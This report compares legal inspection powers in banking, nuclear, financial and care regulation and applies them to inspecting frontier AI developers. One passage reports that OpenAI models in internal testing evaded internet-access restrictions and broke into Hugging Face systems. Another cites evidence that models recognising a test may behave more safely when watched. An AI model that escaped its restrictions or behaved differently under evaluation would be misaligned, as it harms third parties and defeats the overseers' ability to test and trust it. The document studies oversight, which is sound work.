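# Legal powers of entry and document access for inspecting AI companies

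## What an inspection power consists of

An inspection power is a public official's legal right to examine how an organisation works, with or without its consent. Officials hold such rights over hospitals, banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have been subject to much less of this kind of inspection. Outsiders who wanted to check their safety practices have mostly seen what the companies agreed to show, although the European Union and several US states have begun to legislate.

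The companies in question are frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best available. Governments have also set up AI safety institutes to test such models. Two of them, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release. A government body can do this testing without having any legal right to inspect the companies.

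### The component powers

The UK's *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* defines a power of entry as a power in any enactment "to enter land or other premises". It defines an associated power as one connected with entry that allows an official to do something to the premises, or to the people and things found there. The distinction matters because a power of entry alone only lets the official go in. An information power lets an official require documents, data or answers without a visit, usually by written notice.

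The *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, under which the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England, is a convenient example because it contains all of these in four consecutive sections.

The CQC may send someone to enter premises whenever it "considers it necessary or expedient" for any of its regulatory functions, without first suspecting an offence. The visitor must hold the CQC's authorisation and produce proof of it on request, and may enter any premises that are, or that the visitor reasonably believes to be, covered by the Act's list. The scope of that list matters because a power to enter only a company's offices would be of little use for inspecting records and machines in a data centre that the company rents from someone else.

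The Act allows an inspector who has entered the premises to inspect and copy any documents or records. Anyone who holds or is responsible for a record must produce it there on demand, even if the organisation keeps it elsewhere. Without this requirement, the power would be nearly useless for inspecting a modern company, which keeps most of its files off site.

Computers are covered separately. The inspector may access any computer that staff have used in connection with documents or records, check how it operates, and require its records in a form that people can read and take away. The drafters were thinking of computers as places to store records. Such wording would plainly give access to a message archive, but it is much less clear that it would let an official run experiments on an AI model, which is a working program and not a record.

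Seizure goes further than copying because the owner loses the original. The CQC's inspectors may remove documents, records or other items. Officials must take the Home Office's *Code of Practice Powers of Entry* (2014) into account when they use most such powers, and it discourages them from keeping property when a copy or image would do. A copy is usually enough for digital material, so seizure matters mainly where the owner might alter or destroy what is left behind.

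The inspector may also hold private interviews, without the employer in the room, with managers, anyone who works at the premises and, where a company runs the place, its directors and officers. Patients must consent to an interview, but the Act sets no such condition for staff. It also contains no express duty to answer the questions. An inspector can require any person to give the "facilities and assistance" that the inspection needs, and could argue that this includes answers. However, some statutes grant a right to hold an interview without a right to a reply.

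A written demand lets an inspectorate obtain information without a visit, which is cheaper and less disruptive. The CQC may require anyone who carries on or manages a regulated activity, along with various public bodies and contractors, to supply any information or records it considers necessary or expedient to have. The large weakness of written demands is that the recipient does the searching. An official who asks for "all records of safety testing" receives what the company's staff found and judged to fit the description.

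The last element is a duty to explain. Outsiders often find documents hard to interpret. For example, a log may show that a test stopped halfway but not why. The 2008 Act allows ministers to make regulations requiring specified people to explain a document or other relevant matter, at a time and place the CQC chooses. That section imposes no duty to explain until ministers make the regulations and specify who must comply.

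### Trigger, notice and penalty

The practical strength of any of these powers depends on three features. One is the trigger, the condition an official must meet before using the power. "Necessary or expedient" is easy to satisfy. Other statutes set stricter conditions, and the 2012 Act allows ministers to add safeguards to existing powers, including prior approval by a judge and limits on hours, the number of officials and the use of force. The purpose of a visit can also change partway through. In the Home Office's example, a routine inspection turns up signs of an offence. The visit may then become a search for evidence, and the stricter police code may apply.

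The second element of an inspection power is notice. The Home Office generally advises giving reasonable notice, usually at least 48 hours, unless a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit. It accepts that inspectors of an institution may need to arrive unannounced to get "a genuine picture of ordinary day to day processes". The CQC's entry sections set no notice period of their own. How much a warning hampers an inspection depends on the evidence sought. Two days is enough time to coach staff for an interview, but it makes less difference to records of a test that finished months ago, unless someone is prepared to delete them.

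An inspection power also includes a penalty for refusal, called an obstruction offence when the legislature has made refusal a crime. Anyone who obstructs a CQC inspector without reasonable excuse, or who fails to comply with a demand for documents or an explanation, faces a fine of up to level 4 on the standard scale, which is £2,500. That is too little to trouble a large technology company, so any deterrent comes from the criminal conviction and from the regulator's other powers over a business that needs its approval to operate. Under Home Office guidance, an official may use reasonable force only where the legislation expressly permits it, and the CQC's entry sections do not. If a manager blocks the door, the inspector therefore cannot force entry at the time, even though the manager is committing an offence.

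### Power and permission

Officials with a power of entry generally ask for consent as a courtesy, since their right to enter does not depend on it. The Home Office wants them to make a reasonable effort to get consent. If the occupier later withdraws it, the Home Office wants them to explain that they still have the right to enter and to state the penalty for obstruction.

An outside assessor who enters an AI company under an agreement has only the rights that the agreement grants. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic chose to redact nothing, but METR had no statutory power to rely on if it had chosen otherwise. Such arrangements were usual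 at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, who found that developers granted access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders could rarely see, and had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Such contracts still have value, since a company that breaks one may face a claim for damages. Permission can also allow more access than a statute does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, promised embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer, "employee-like access". An assessor who is refused information also has some recourse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds information without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. This works if investors, insurers or customers are waiting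 for the auditor's opinion. Otherwise, the company can refuse, accept criticism in the report and carry on.

A company can also decline to renew a voluntary agreement, whereas a legal power lasts until the legislature changes it. A legal power also applies to developers that would never have signed an agreement, as well as to those that volunteered. The second point seems more important, since the companies most willing to admit assessors are not necessarily the ones that most need inspecting.

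### Model access and organisational access

AI companies hold two different kinds of evidence. One comes from model access, which is the ability to test the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into levels. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the tester can examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further. The length of access matters as much as its depth. The paper also reports evaluation periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute was among the evaluators that had under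 a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025.

Even inspectors with generous access to a model may misjudge how safe it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model able to recognise a test may behave more safely in it than in ordinary use.

Organisational access covers a company's documents, messages, procedures and staff. Brundage and colleagues say it can include board minutes, incident reports, approval emails, interviews with executives, informal conversations with employees and attendance at meetings.

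Inspectors can judge safety culture only with the second sort of access, because querying a model will not reveal it. The term refers, roughly, to how people in an organisation behave when safety conflicts with something else they want, such as meeting a launch date. Two developers could release models that perform identically in every test, one after a careful review and the other after managers overruled everybody who asked for more time. The second developer was lucky, and an inspector would want to know that before its next release.

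Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from a part. For example, an auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that staff use internally, leaving a false impression of the company. Their proposed grades of audit show what a better audit requires. In the lowest grade, the auditor spends a few weeks on queries and company statements, and cannot detect a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. The next grade takes months and includes decision records and interviews across several teams. An auditor at that level could report that "the release gate was followed", meaning that the model passed the checks the company had set for itself before launch.

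Some harm also occurs before a model is released. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) treat the incident as a consequence of testing models from outside while leaving internal practices largely unexamined. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the more specific claim that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught it. Both groups want evaluators inside companies, and Apollo hopes to supply some of them, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The reasoning still holds, because a test of the finished model comes too late to prevent a break-in during its development.

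Inspectors still need access to the model. Employees can be honest and careful but wrong about what their model can do, and an inspector who has only their word and their files will repeat the mistake. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, therefore calls for independent assessment of both the systems and the companies' practices.

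### The release-decision case

An invented case makes the regimes easier to compare. A frontier AI developer is about to release a new model. Its safety lead objects. Managers cut the remaining tests short, and the release goes ahead. Some weeks later an inspector wants to establish whether the company followed its own rules and what became of the objection. The inspector asks for:

- the messages in which staff argued about the release;
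- the test records, including those of tests that staff planned and never finished;
- private interviews with three employees, namely the safety lead, the engineer who ran the tests and the executive who approved the release;
- the model itself, to run the missing tests.

To get the messages and test records, an inspector needs a power to inspect and copy them or to demand them in writing. For the unfinished tests, the company probably also needs to be under a duty to explain them. Interviews require a separate power, and they are much less useful if a company lawyer sits in. Access to the model may also need its own power, because a right to read records on a computer may not include a right to experiment with a model running on it. For each regime, the later sections consider which of these four things the inspector would get and what the company would risk by refusing.

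## How bank and nuclear inspectors gained the right to enter

Bank examiners hold the oldest of these powers. The US Congress created national banks during the Civil War, and the National Bank Act of 1864 put them under federal examination. Nuclear inspectors gained similar powers about ninety years later. In both industries, a business needed the government's permission to operate, and the government made inspection a condition of that permission.

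### Bank examination in the United States

Bank examiners still get their power from section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, which descends from the 1864 Act and is set out in govinfo's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, appoints the examiners and sends them in as often as he or she thinks necessary. They may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, and they must then write a full report on its condition.

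This wording is much shorter than the Care Quality Commission's four sections. It does not mention premises, records or computers. Congress specified what to examine but not how, so the power did not need rewriting when banks moved from ledgers to databases. Examiners also do not need a trigger, such as a suspicion, to begin an examination.

In 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, Congress extended examination to affiliates, which are companies tied to a bank by ownership or control. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and may forfeit its rights and franchises. Penalizing the bank makes sense because it has a charter to lose, which the affiliate may not. Section 481 sets no penalty for a refusal by the bank itself, so the Comptroller relies on other statutes and, ultimately, on power over the bank's charter. AI developers, like banks,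 spread their work over subsidiaries and partners, so a law that bound only the parent company would not cover all of it.

The 1933 amendments also allowed the Comptroller to publish an examination report if the bank had not acted on its recommendations within 120 days. The Comptroller must give the bank 90 days' notice before publishing. A bad report could start a run on the bank, which makes the threat severe but also means a Comptroller would hesitate to carry it out.

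Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, but a client who shows them to an outsider normally loses that right against everyone else too. A bank that gave its examiner a legal memo might therefore have had to give the same memo to anyone who later sued it. Under section 1828(x) of the same title, a bank that submits information to a banking regulator in the course of supervision keeps whatever privilege it had against other people. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that this protection spares banks from choosing between a mandatory disclosure and their privilege.

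Lawyers disagree about whether a bank examiner can demand privileged papers. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine all their records, whereas privilege usually constrains securities investigators and prosecutors. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disagrees, relying on Supreme Court decisions about why clients must be able to speak freely to their lawyers. Section 1828(x) gives the second view some support, since it protects papers that a bank submits but does not require the bank to submit them. Even so, a bank that depends on its regulator's good opinion has a strong reason to hand them over.

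If managers at an AI company copied a lawyer into every argument about a release, the company could claim attorney-client privilege over much of the record. The claim might fail for messages that did not really seek legal advice, but sorting them out would take time. A rule like section 1828(x) would at least prevent the company from arguing that showing the messages to an inspector would expose them to plaintiffs.

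### Document demands and warrants in the United Kingdom

British financial regulators can demand documents without a warrant but need one to enter by force. Under section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can send an authorised firm a written notice requiring specified information or documents by a reasonable deadline. An officer with written authorisation can demand the same things "without delay". The regulator can also require the firm to verify the information and authenticate the documents.

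The power covers other companies in the firm's group, the people who control the firm, and firms that used to be authorised, so a firm cannot escape questions about its past by leaving the industry. The main limit is that the regulator must reasonably need the material to carry out its functions.

A firm that receives a notice still searches its own files. Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* partly addresses this by letting a regulator obtain a report from a "skilled person", meaning an outside expert. The regulator can appoint the expert or make the firm appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm, and anyone who has provided it with services on the matter, must give the expert all the help the expert reasonably requires. A court can enforce that duty by injunction. In every case the FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays, according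 to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*.

The section 166 power is the older power closest to the outside evaluation of AI models, where specialists often know more than any official. Under section 166, a skilled person answers the regulator's question, and the firm has no veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review. However, section 166 only provides for a report to the regulator, whereas METR's review was made public.

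The FCA uses the power sparingly, and commissioned 28 skilled persons reports in the year to March 2026. Wiles (2025), in *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025*, reported six for July to September 2025, down from seven in the previous quarter and 14 a year earlier. The FCA's *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q3* lists 11 for the following quarter, and its *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4* lists four. Three of the last 15 concerned governance, accountability, strategy and culture, the category nearest to a review of safety culture.

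Entry by force requires a warrant. Under section 176, which appears in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, a justice of the peace may issue one on any of three grounds:

- someone has failed to comply with an information requirement, and the material is on the premises;
- the premises belong to an authorised firm or certain related businesses, and a demand would lead to refusal or to the removal or destruction of the material;
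- someone has committed one of a set of serious offences, and the evidence faces the same risk.

A constable carries out the warrant and may search, seize documents, use reasonable force and require anyone on the premises to explain a document. The regulator's staff may accompany the constable if the warrant authorises them, but can use these powers only under the constable's supervision. These powers are stronger than a CQC inspector's, but the regulator must first persuade a magistrate to issue the warrant.

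Section 177, also in Part XI, sets heavier penalties than the CQC's £2,500 fine. If a firm ignores a demand without a reasonable excuse, the High Court can treat the firm and its directors as if they were in contempt of court. Lying to an investigator or destroying relevant documents carries up to two years in prison. The offence of destroying documents applies as soon as a person suspects an investigation is likely.

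It can be hard to prove that someone destroyed documents to obstruct an investigation. BCLP's *FCA fail to secure conviction in first criminal prosecution* describes the FCA's first prosecution for destroying documents. The FCA had been investigating a man for insider dealing in shares on which he had apparently made about £3.78 million. It dropped that investigation but charged him in September 2019 for allegedly deleting WhatsApp from his phone. The jury acquitted him. A defendant escapes liability by showing that he did not intend to conceal facts from the investigator, and people delete messaging apps for many reasons. AI company staff also argue with each other over chat, so an inspector would do better to secure the messages early than to rely on a prosecution afterwards.

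### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoided the problem of giving plants notice of inspections by stationing inspectors there permanently. Its inspection rule dates from 1956. The version in force in February 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Inspections*, requires companies that hold or apply for a licence to allow inspection of their records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC added detailed provisions for resident inspectors.

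The operator must provide a rent-free office that only NRC staff may use, with heating, light and cleaning. The rule suggests 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The office must be convenient to the plant and have "both visual and acoustic privacy", so an employee can talk to the inspector without colleagues seeing or hearing.

Plant operators must give inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once the inspectors have passed identity, security and radiation checks. The NRC chose the comparison with employees after people who commented on the draft asked for it. In October 1979, the company that ran the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote that an inspector had questioned its access procedures. The NRC's position was that, outside certain areas, inspectors must have immediate access without an escort. An escort slows an inspector down and can tell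 managers where the inspector is heading. In 1988, the NRC also required reactor operators to ensure that their staff do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC has recently cut back the inspections that rely on this access. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes approved in March 2026. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, they cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. Each operating plant keeps two resident inspectors, but the NRC will do more inspections remotely and record fewer findings of very low significance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that the NRC eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important requirements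 into other procedures. In 2025 it had also begun steering inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each procedure.

The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that the discarded procedures found few problems. This is reasonable, but a procedure may find few problems partly because operators know that someone will check, and the number of findings cannot distinguish this effect from safer plants. The cuts also show that even when an agency has a right of access, how much it inspects depends on its budget and political instructions. The NRC cites both an act of Congress and an executive order as reasons for the cuts.

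### Compulsory answers at British nuclear sites

Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Its nuclear inspectors now work for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and Schedule 8 of the *Energy Act 2013* lists their powers. Each inspector carries a written instrument of appointment and has only the powers it grants. An authorised inspector may enter any premises at a reasonable time if he or she has reason to believe it necessary, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. An inspector who expects serious obstruction can bring a constable.

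The schedule covers interviews, where the Health and Social Care Act left a gap. An ONR inspector can require anyone likely to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The person may nominate someone to be present, and prosecutors cannot use the answers against that person or their spouse. Besides being fair, this protection gives an engineer who knows about it less reason to answer vaguely. Anyone who tries to stop another person from answering commits an offence, so a manager who told staff to keep quiet would risk prosecution.

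An inspector can also demand documents in any form, check how a computer works, and forbid people to disturb premises or objects during an investigation. If an article appears likely to endanger health or safety, the inspector can have it dismantled or tested. The schedule does not let inspectors compel anyone to produce legally privileged documents. A person who defies a requirement can face up to two years in prison.

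The *Energy Act 2013* also lets ONR inspectors issue an improvement notice, which requires someone to correct a breach of the law, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious personal injury. A prohibition notice can take effect immediately. The recipient can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the activity must stay stopped in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends the notice. Section 481 does not give an individual bank examiner a similar power to stop dangerous work.

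### International safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states, which cannot be licensed or prosecuted like companies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the agency's standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. The IAEA's benchmark for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb.

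Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared facilities. The agreement also allows special inspections when the IAEA needs more information or access to other locations, but the IAEA must consult the state first. If the state refuses, the IAEA's governing board can demand urgent action and report the matter to the UN Security Council, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

Inspections in Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a state had declared. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared material for years without reporting a diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA visited regularly, in buildings its inspectors had no routine access to. Documents were as important as measurements. In September 1991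 inspectors found papers on weapons design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days when they refused to hand the papers over.

In North Korea, the IAEA's accounting checks produced good evidence of a false declaration. The country had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's analysis of samples in 1992 pointed to several operations. In February 1993 the IAEA followed the right procedure and requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

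The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. Once they are inspecting a site, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. A site's operator could not remove a uranium enrichment plant in two hours but might be able to delete some files. States can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the IAEA can still do its job. The Protocol binds only states that choose to join it, so it does not remove the problem that North Korea posed.

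### Ample access and slow action at Silicon Valley Bank

Even very good access is of little use if the inspectorate does not act. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, had examination powers comparable to the Comptroller's. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix those they identified.

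Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed the following March. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency", as quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The reviews attributed some of the delay to a change in supervisory culture under Barr's predecessor. Supervisors in New York were similarly slow with Signature Bank, which failed the same month.

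The case is weak evidence against examination, because there is usually no public review when supervisors persuade a bank to correct a problem early. It does show that supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. Supervisory findings are also normally confidential, so most depositors could not have known that the bank had 31 of them. An AI inspectorate would find it even harder to get problems fixed in time, because drafting an enforcement action can take months, and a company may release its next model before the draft is finished.

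### Capture and rotation

Delay can also come from inspectors' sympathy with the people they inspect. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because an inspector who spends years in the same building makes friends there, depends on staff for explanations and may hope for a better-paid job with the company. Some of the sympathy will be justified, which makes it hard to tell when it has gone too far.

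In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, examined the culture of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis. He found staff who were too deferential to the banks they supervised. One person he interviewed said they saw regulatory capture within three weeks of starting the job.

The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at a site, and US banking regulators also move the examiners who lead work at large banks. US law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave government, from taking a paid job with a bank they recently oversaw. But a new inspector needs time to learn the plant or the bank, and until then may be easier to mislead than the old one.

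Rotating inspectors would be harder in AI. There are few frontier developers, so an inspector moved from one developer would probably be assigned to a direct competitor and bring knowledge of the first developer's methods. Relatively few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and developers pay them far more than governments do. An AI inspectorate would probably have to rely more on limiting inspectors' later employment and sending them in pairs than on rotating them often.

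### Where AI differs

AI proposals have borrowed parts of these older regimes. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In 2026, Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators employee-like access, which is close to the NRC's 1979 standard but rests on an agreement instead of law.

The IAEA comparison is the weaker of the two. Plutonium is scarce, hard to make and measurable, so inspectors can check whether any is missing. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a stocktake would not reveal that someone had copied them. Inspectors could count the specialised chips used for training, but they would learn only how much computing power a company has, not what it did with that power or why it decided that a model was safe. Iraq is the more useful lesson, since a developer could also leave its riskiest internal model undeclared.

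An official can copy a company's entire message archive without interrupting its business, which was never possible with a room full of ledgers. But staff can also delete or alter digital records quickly, so the ONR's power to order that things stay undisturbed may be more useful at an AI company than at a reactor. An inspectorate that held copies of the weights of several leading models would become an attractive target for thieves, so it would usually be better to test a model on the developer's own machines.

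The most important difference is that frontier AI developers generally need no licence to train or release a model, so regulators have nothing equivalent to withdraw. A bank that refuses entry to its examiners risks losing its charter, and a reactor operator that refuses the NRC risks losing its licence. Few would do either, even if the fine were zero. Copying the entry powers of a banking statute would therefore leave out much of what makes banks comply, and an AI inspection law has to supply its own sanctions, such as large fines, personal liability for executives or a power to stop a release.

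### The release-decision case

Suppose that each regime applied to the AI developer whose managers cut its tests short and released a model over the safety lead's objection.

A US bank examiner would have a claim to the messages and the test records, since both clearly belong to the company's "affairs". Privilege might cover any messages that sought legal advice. The examiner could question the executive under oath, and probably the safety lead. It is less certain that the examiner could question the engineer, because section 481 covers a bank's "officers and agents" and adds "employees" only for affiliates. The examination power is broad enough to support tests on the model, but the section does not explicitly require the company to provide the computing power for them.

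The FCA could send a written demand for the messages and test records, and appoint investigators with power to compel answers from the three employees. Its best way to examine the model would be through an AI testing firm acting as a skilled person. The firm could complete the missing tests at the developer's expense, and the developer would have to give it all the assistance it reasonably required, which arguably includes running the model. If the developer refused, it could face an injunction or contempt proceedings. If it seemed likely to delete the messages, the FCA could ask for a warrant.

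A resident inspector under the NRC's rule might not need to reconstruct the decision. The inspector could have noticed the tests stopping, and the safety lead could have come to the inspector's private office that week to explain why. The rule gives inspectors access to records and activities, and a company that refused it would put its operating licence at risk. But the rule's text does not expressly require anyone to answer questions, and it is unclear whether watching a company's activities would include running new experiments on its model.

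The ONR's powers would be the strongest for interviews. All three employees would have to answer and sign a declaration, although the company might press them to nominate its lawyer as the person allowed to sit in. The inspector could order the company to preserve its messages and test logs, but could test the model only if it counted as an "article" that endangers health or safety, a question nobody drafting a nuclear statute had reason to consider. An inspector who believed that the release risked serious personal injury could stop it the same day with a prohibition notice.

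An IAEA-style inspector would get the least access. Routine inspections would cover only the models and records that the state had declared, and the inspector would have to ask the government for anything else. The state would probably not have declared the safety lead's objection.

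## The Care Quality Commission's powers since 2008

Of the older inspectorates, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) probably has the most relevant experience for AI, because it rates how well leaders run an organisation. It began work in April 2009, replacing three earlier bodies, and gives most of the services it inspects a public rating. Its inspection powers come from sections 60 to 65 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*. Parliament has since adjusted the list of bodies that must answer written demands, but has not changed the wording of the sections on entry and inspection. The quality of the CQC's inspections has changed a great deal over the same period, so its history gives some idea of how much the powers achieve by themselves.

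### Where inspectors may go

Section 60, in *Part 1 The Care Quality Commission*, allows the CQC to inspect regulated activities, NHS care, adult social services, and the work of English NHS bodies and local authorities. A regulated activity is a kind of care that nobody may provide without registering with the CQC. The CQC may inspect only for its "regulatory functions". These include registering and reviewing providers but exclude giving advice and reviewing research, so the CQC could not enter a hospital just to collect material for a study.

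Section 62 allows entry if the CQC "considers it necessary or expedient" for those functions. "Expedient" means little more than useful, so the CQC need not try other methods first. Because the test is what the CQC "considers" necessary or expedient, a provider that objected would have to persuade a court that the CQC's view was unreasonable, not just mistaken.

The definition of regulated premises is more open to dispute. A private company's building qualifies if the company uses it for a regulated activity, or for NHS care or adult social services. A building that an English NHS body or local authority owns or controls qualifies however it is used. An NHS trust's headquarters therefore falls within the definition, but a private hospital group could argue that it carries on no regulated activity at an office where nobody treats patients. An AI law would need a test based on ownership or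 control to cover the developer's headquarters, and one based on use to cover its rented data centres.

The definition includes vehicles, such as ambulances, but largely leaves out private homes. Receiving NHS care or an adult social service in a place "used wholly or mainly as a private dwelling" does not make that place regulated premises. The official notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2008* confirm that home care gives inspectors no right to enter without consent, though they can still examine the care agency's records of its visits. Engineers who work from home would pose a similar problem for an AI inspectorate. Parliament would be unlikely to let officials into their houses, so the law would have to require the engineers to produce their laptops or files.

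None of the six sections requires a warrant, so an inspector can enter unannounced without asking a magistrate, but cannot force entry. Green and Jackson (2020), in *The Care Quality Commission*, a barristers' guide to the regulator, report that in practice the CQC arranged most visits in advance, normally with two weeks' written notice, and might tell the provider what inspectors wanted to see. The CQC gives this notice by choice and can skip it when a warning would spoil the evidence.

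### What inspectors may examine and ask

Once inside, an inspector may examine "the state and management of the premises" and the treatment of people receiving care there, and may take measurements, photographs and recordings. The inspector may also inspect records, expressly including personal and medical ones. The official notes add that computer records must be handed over in "non-encrypted" form.

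Inspectors can seize documents and "other items" without suspecting a crime. Section 63 sets no deadline for returning them and does not require inspectors to leave copies. Removing a hospital's only set of patient notes would therefore be dangerous.

Inspectors who are registered doctors or nurses may also examine a patient in private if they have reason to believe that the patient is not receiving proper care. They need the patient's consent, unless the patient is unable to give it. This is the closest thing in the Act to testing an AI model, because the inspector looks directly at the results of the organisation's work. Parliament has reserved the task for people trained to do it.

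The power to hold private interviews extends to "any person working at the premises", which is broad enough to cover agency nurses and contractors, whoever pays them. But the phrase is in the present tense, so it excludes a nurse who resigned last month. According to the official notes, the CQC can still interview other people if they agree. The power also covers directors and company officers, even if they work elsewhere.

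Under section 64, the Commission can send written demands to care providers and public bodies, but not to a software company that only stores a care home's files. An inspector visiting the home has a wider power under section 63, which applies to "any person holding or accountable for documents or records" and so can cover the software company.

Recipients of these letters tend to treat them as a warning. Weightmans' *Can the CQC demand information?*, a law firm's guide for care providers, says that a section 64 request almost certainly means the CQC is considering enforcement. It recommends early legal advice and a reply that also addresses the CQC's likely concerns. A law firm has an interest in recommending lawyers, but the advice is sensible, so the CQC will often receive a reply prepared as a defence.

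Weightmans also treat the section 65 duty to explain documents as already binding on providers, although it depends on ministers making regulations. An AI law could avoid this uncertainty by putting the duty in the statute and naming who owes it.

When the CQC inspects for registration purposes, section 61 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008* requires it to write a report, send it to the provider without delay and publish it. Section 46 also requires it to publish its assessments of how providers perform. According to Green and Jackson, a provider has 10 days to challenge the evidence in a draft report. After publication, it can ask for a review only on the ground that the CQC did not follow its own process. It has no right to appeal against a rating, but it can complain to an ombudsman or ask a court for judicial review.

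### The cost of refusing

The offences in sections 63, 64 and 65 each carry a maximum fine of £2,500 and no prison term. The CQC must bring any prosecution within 12 months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence.

The CQC has much more power over a provider's registration. It can attach conditions that limit what a provider does and where. It can also suspend or cancel the registration, though Green and Jackson note that it does so less often than it imposes conditions. Providing regulated care without registration is a crime. If the CQC believes people will or may come to harm, it can impose a condition or suspension urgently, and an appeal does not delay its effect. The CQC can also prosecute unsafe care as a separate offence, punishable by an unlimited fine. In 2017, for example, a court fined Southern Health, an NHS trust, £125,000.

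### Digital records and confidential information

Most care records are now digital, and the CQC has issued guidance on how inspectors should read them. In *Accessing digital records on site visits*, it calls on providers to show records promptly when inspectors ask. *Digital record systems*, its 2024 guidance for adult social care, lets inspectors log in on the provider's computers during a visit but not from their own laptops or off site. Under this guidance, providers should offer a guest account, read-only if possible, so that nobody changes a record by accident. Inspectors should not use an absent person's login, and a member of staff should help them if they cannot use the system alone.

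This arrangement protects the records, but an inspector who relies on staff to operate the system reveals to them which records are of interest. A guest account may also show only part of the system. An AI inspectorate using read-only access would need to check what the account could reach, and would want the company to log any deletions made during the visit.

The CQC looks at record systems when it judges governance but, according to its *Assessing and inspecting*, it does not assess the systems' "technical functioning, or capabilities". It therefore does not test software, although it has a statutory right to check how a computer operates.

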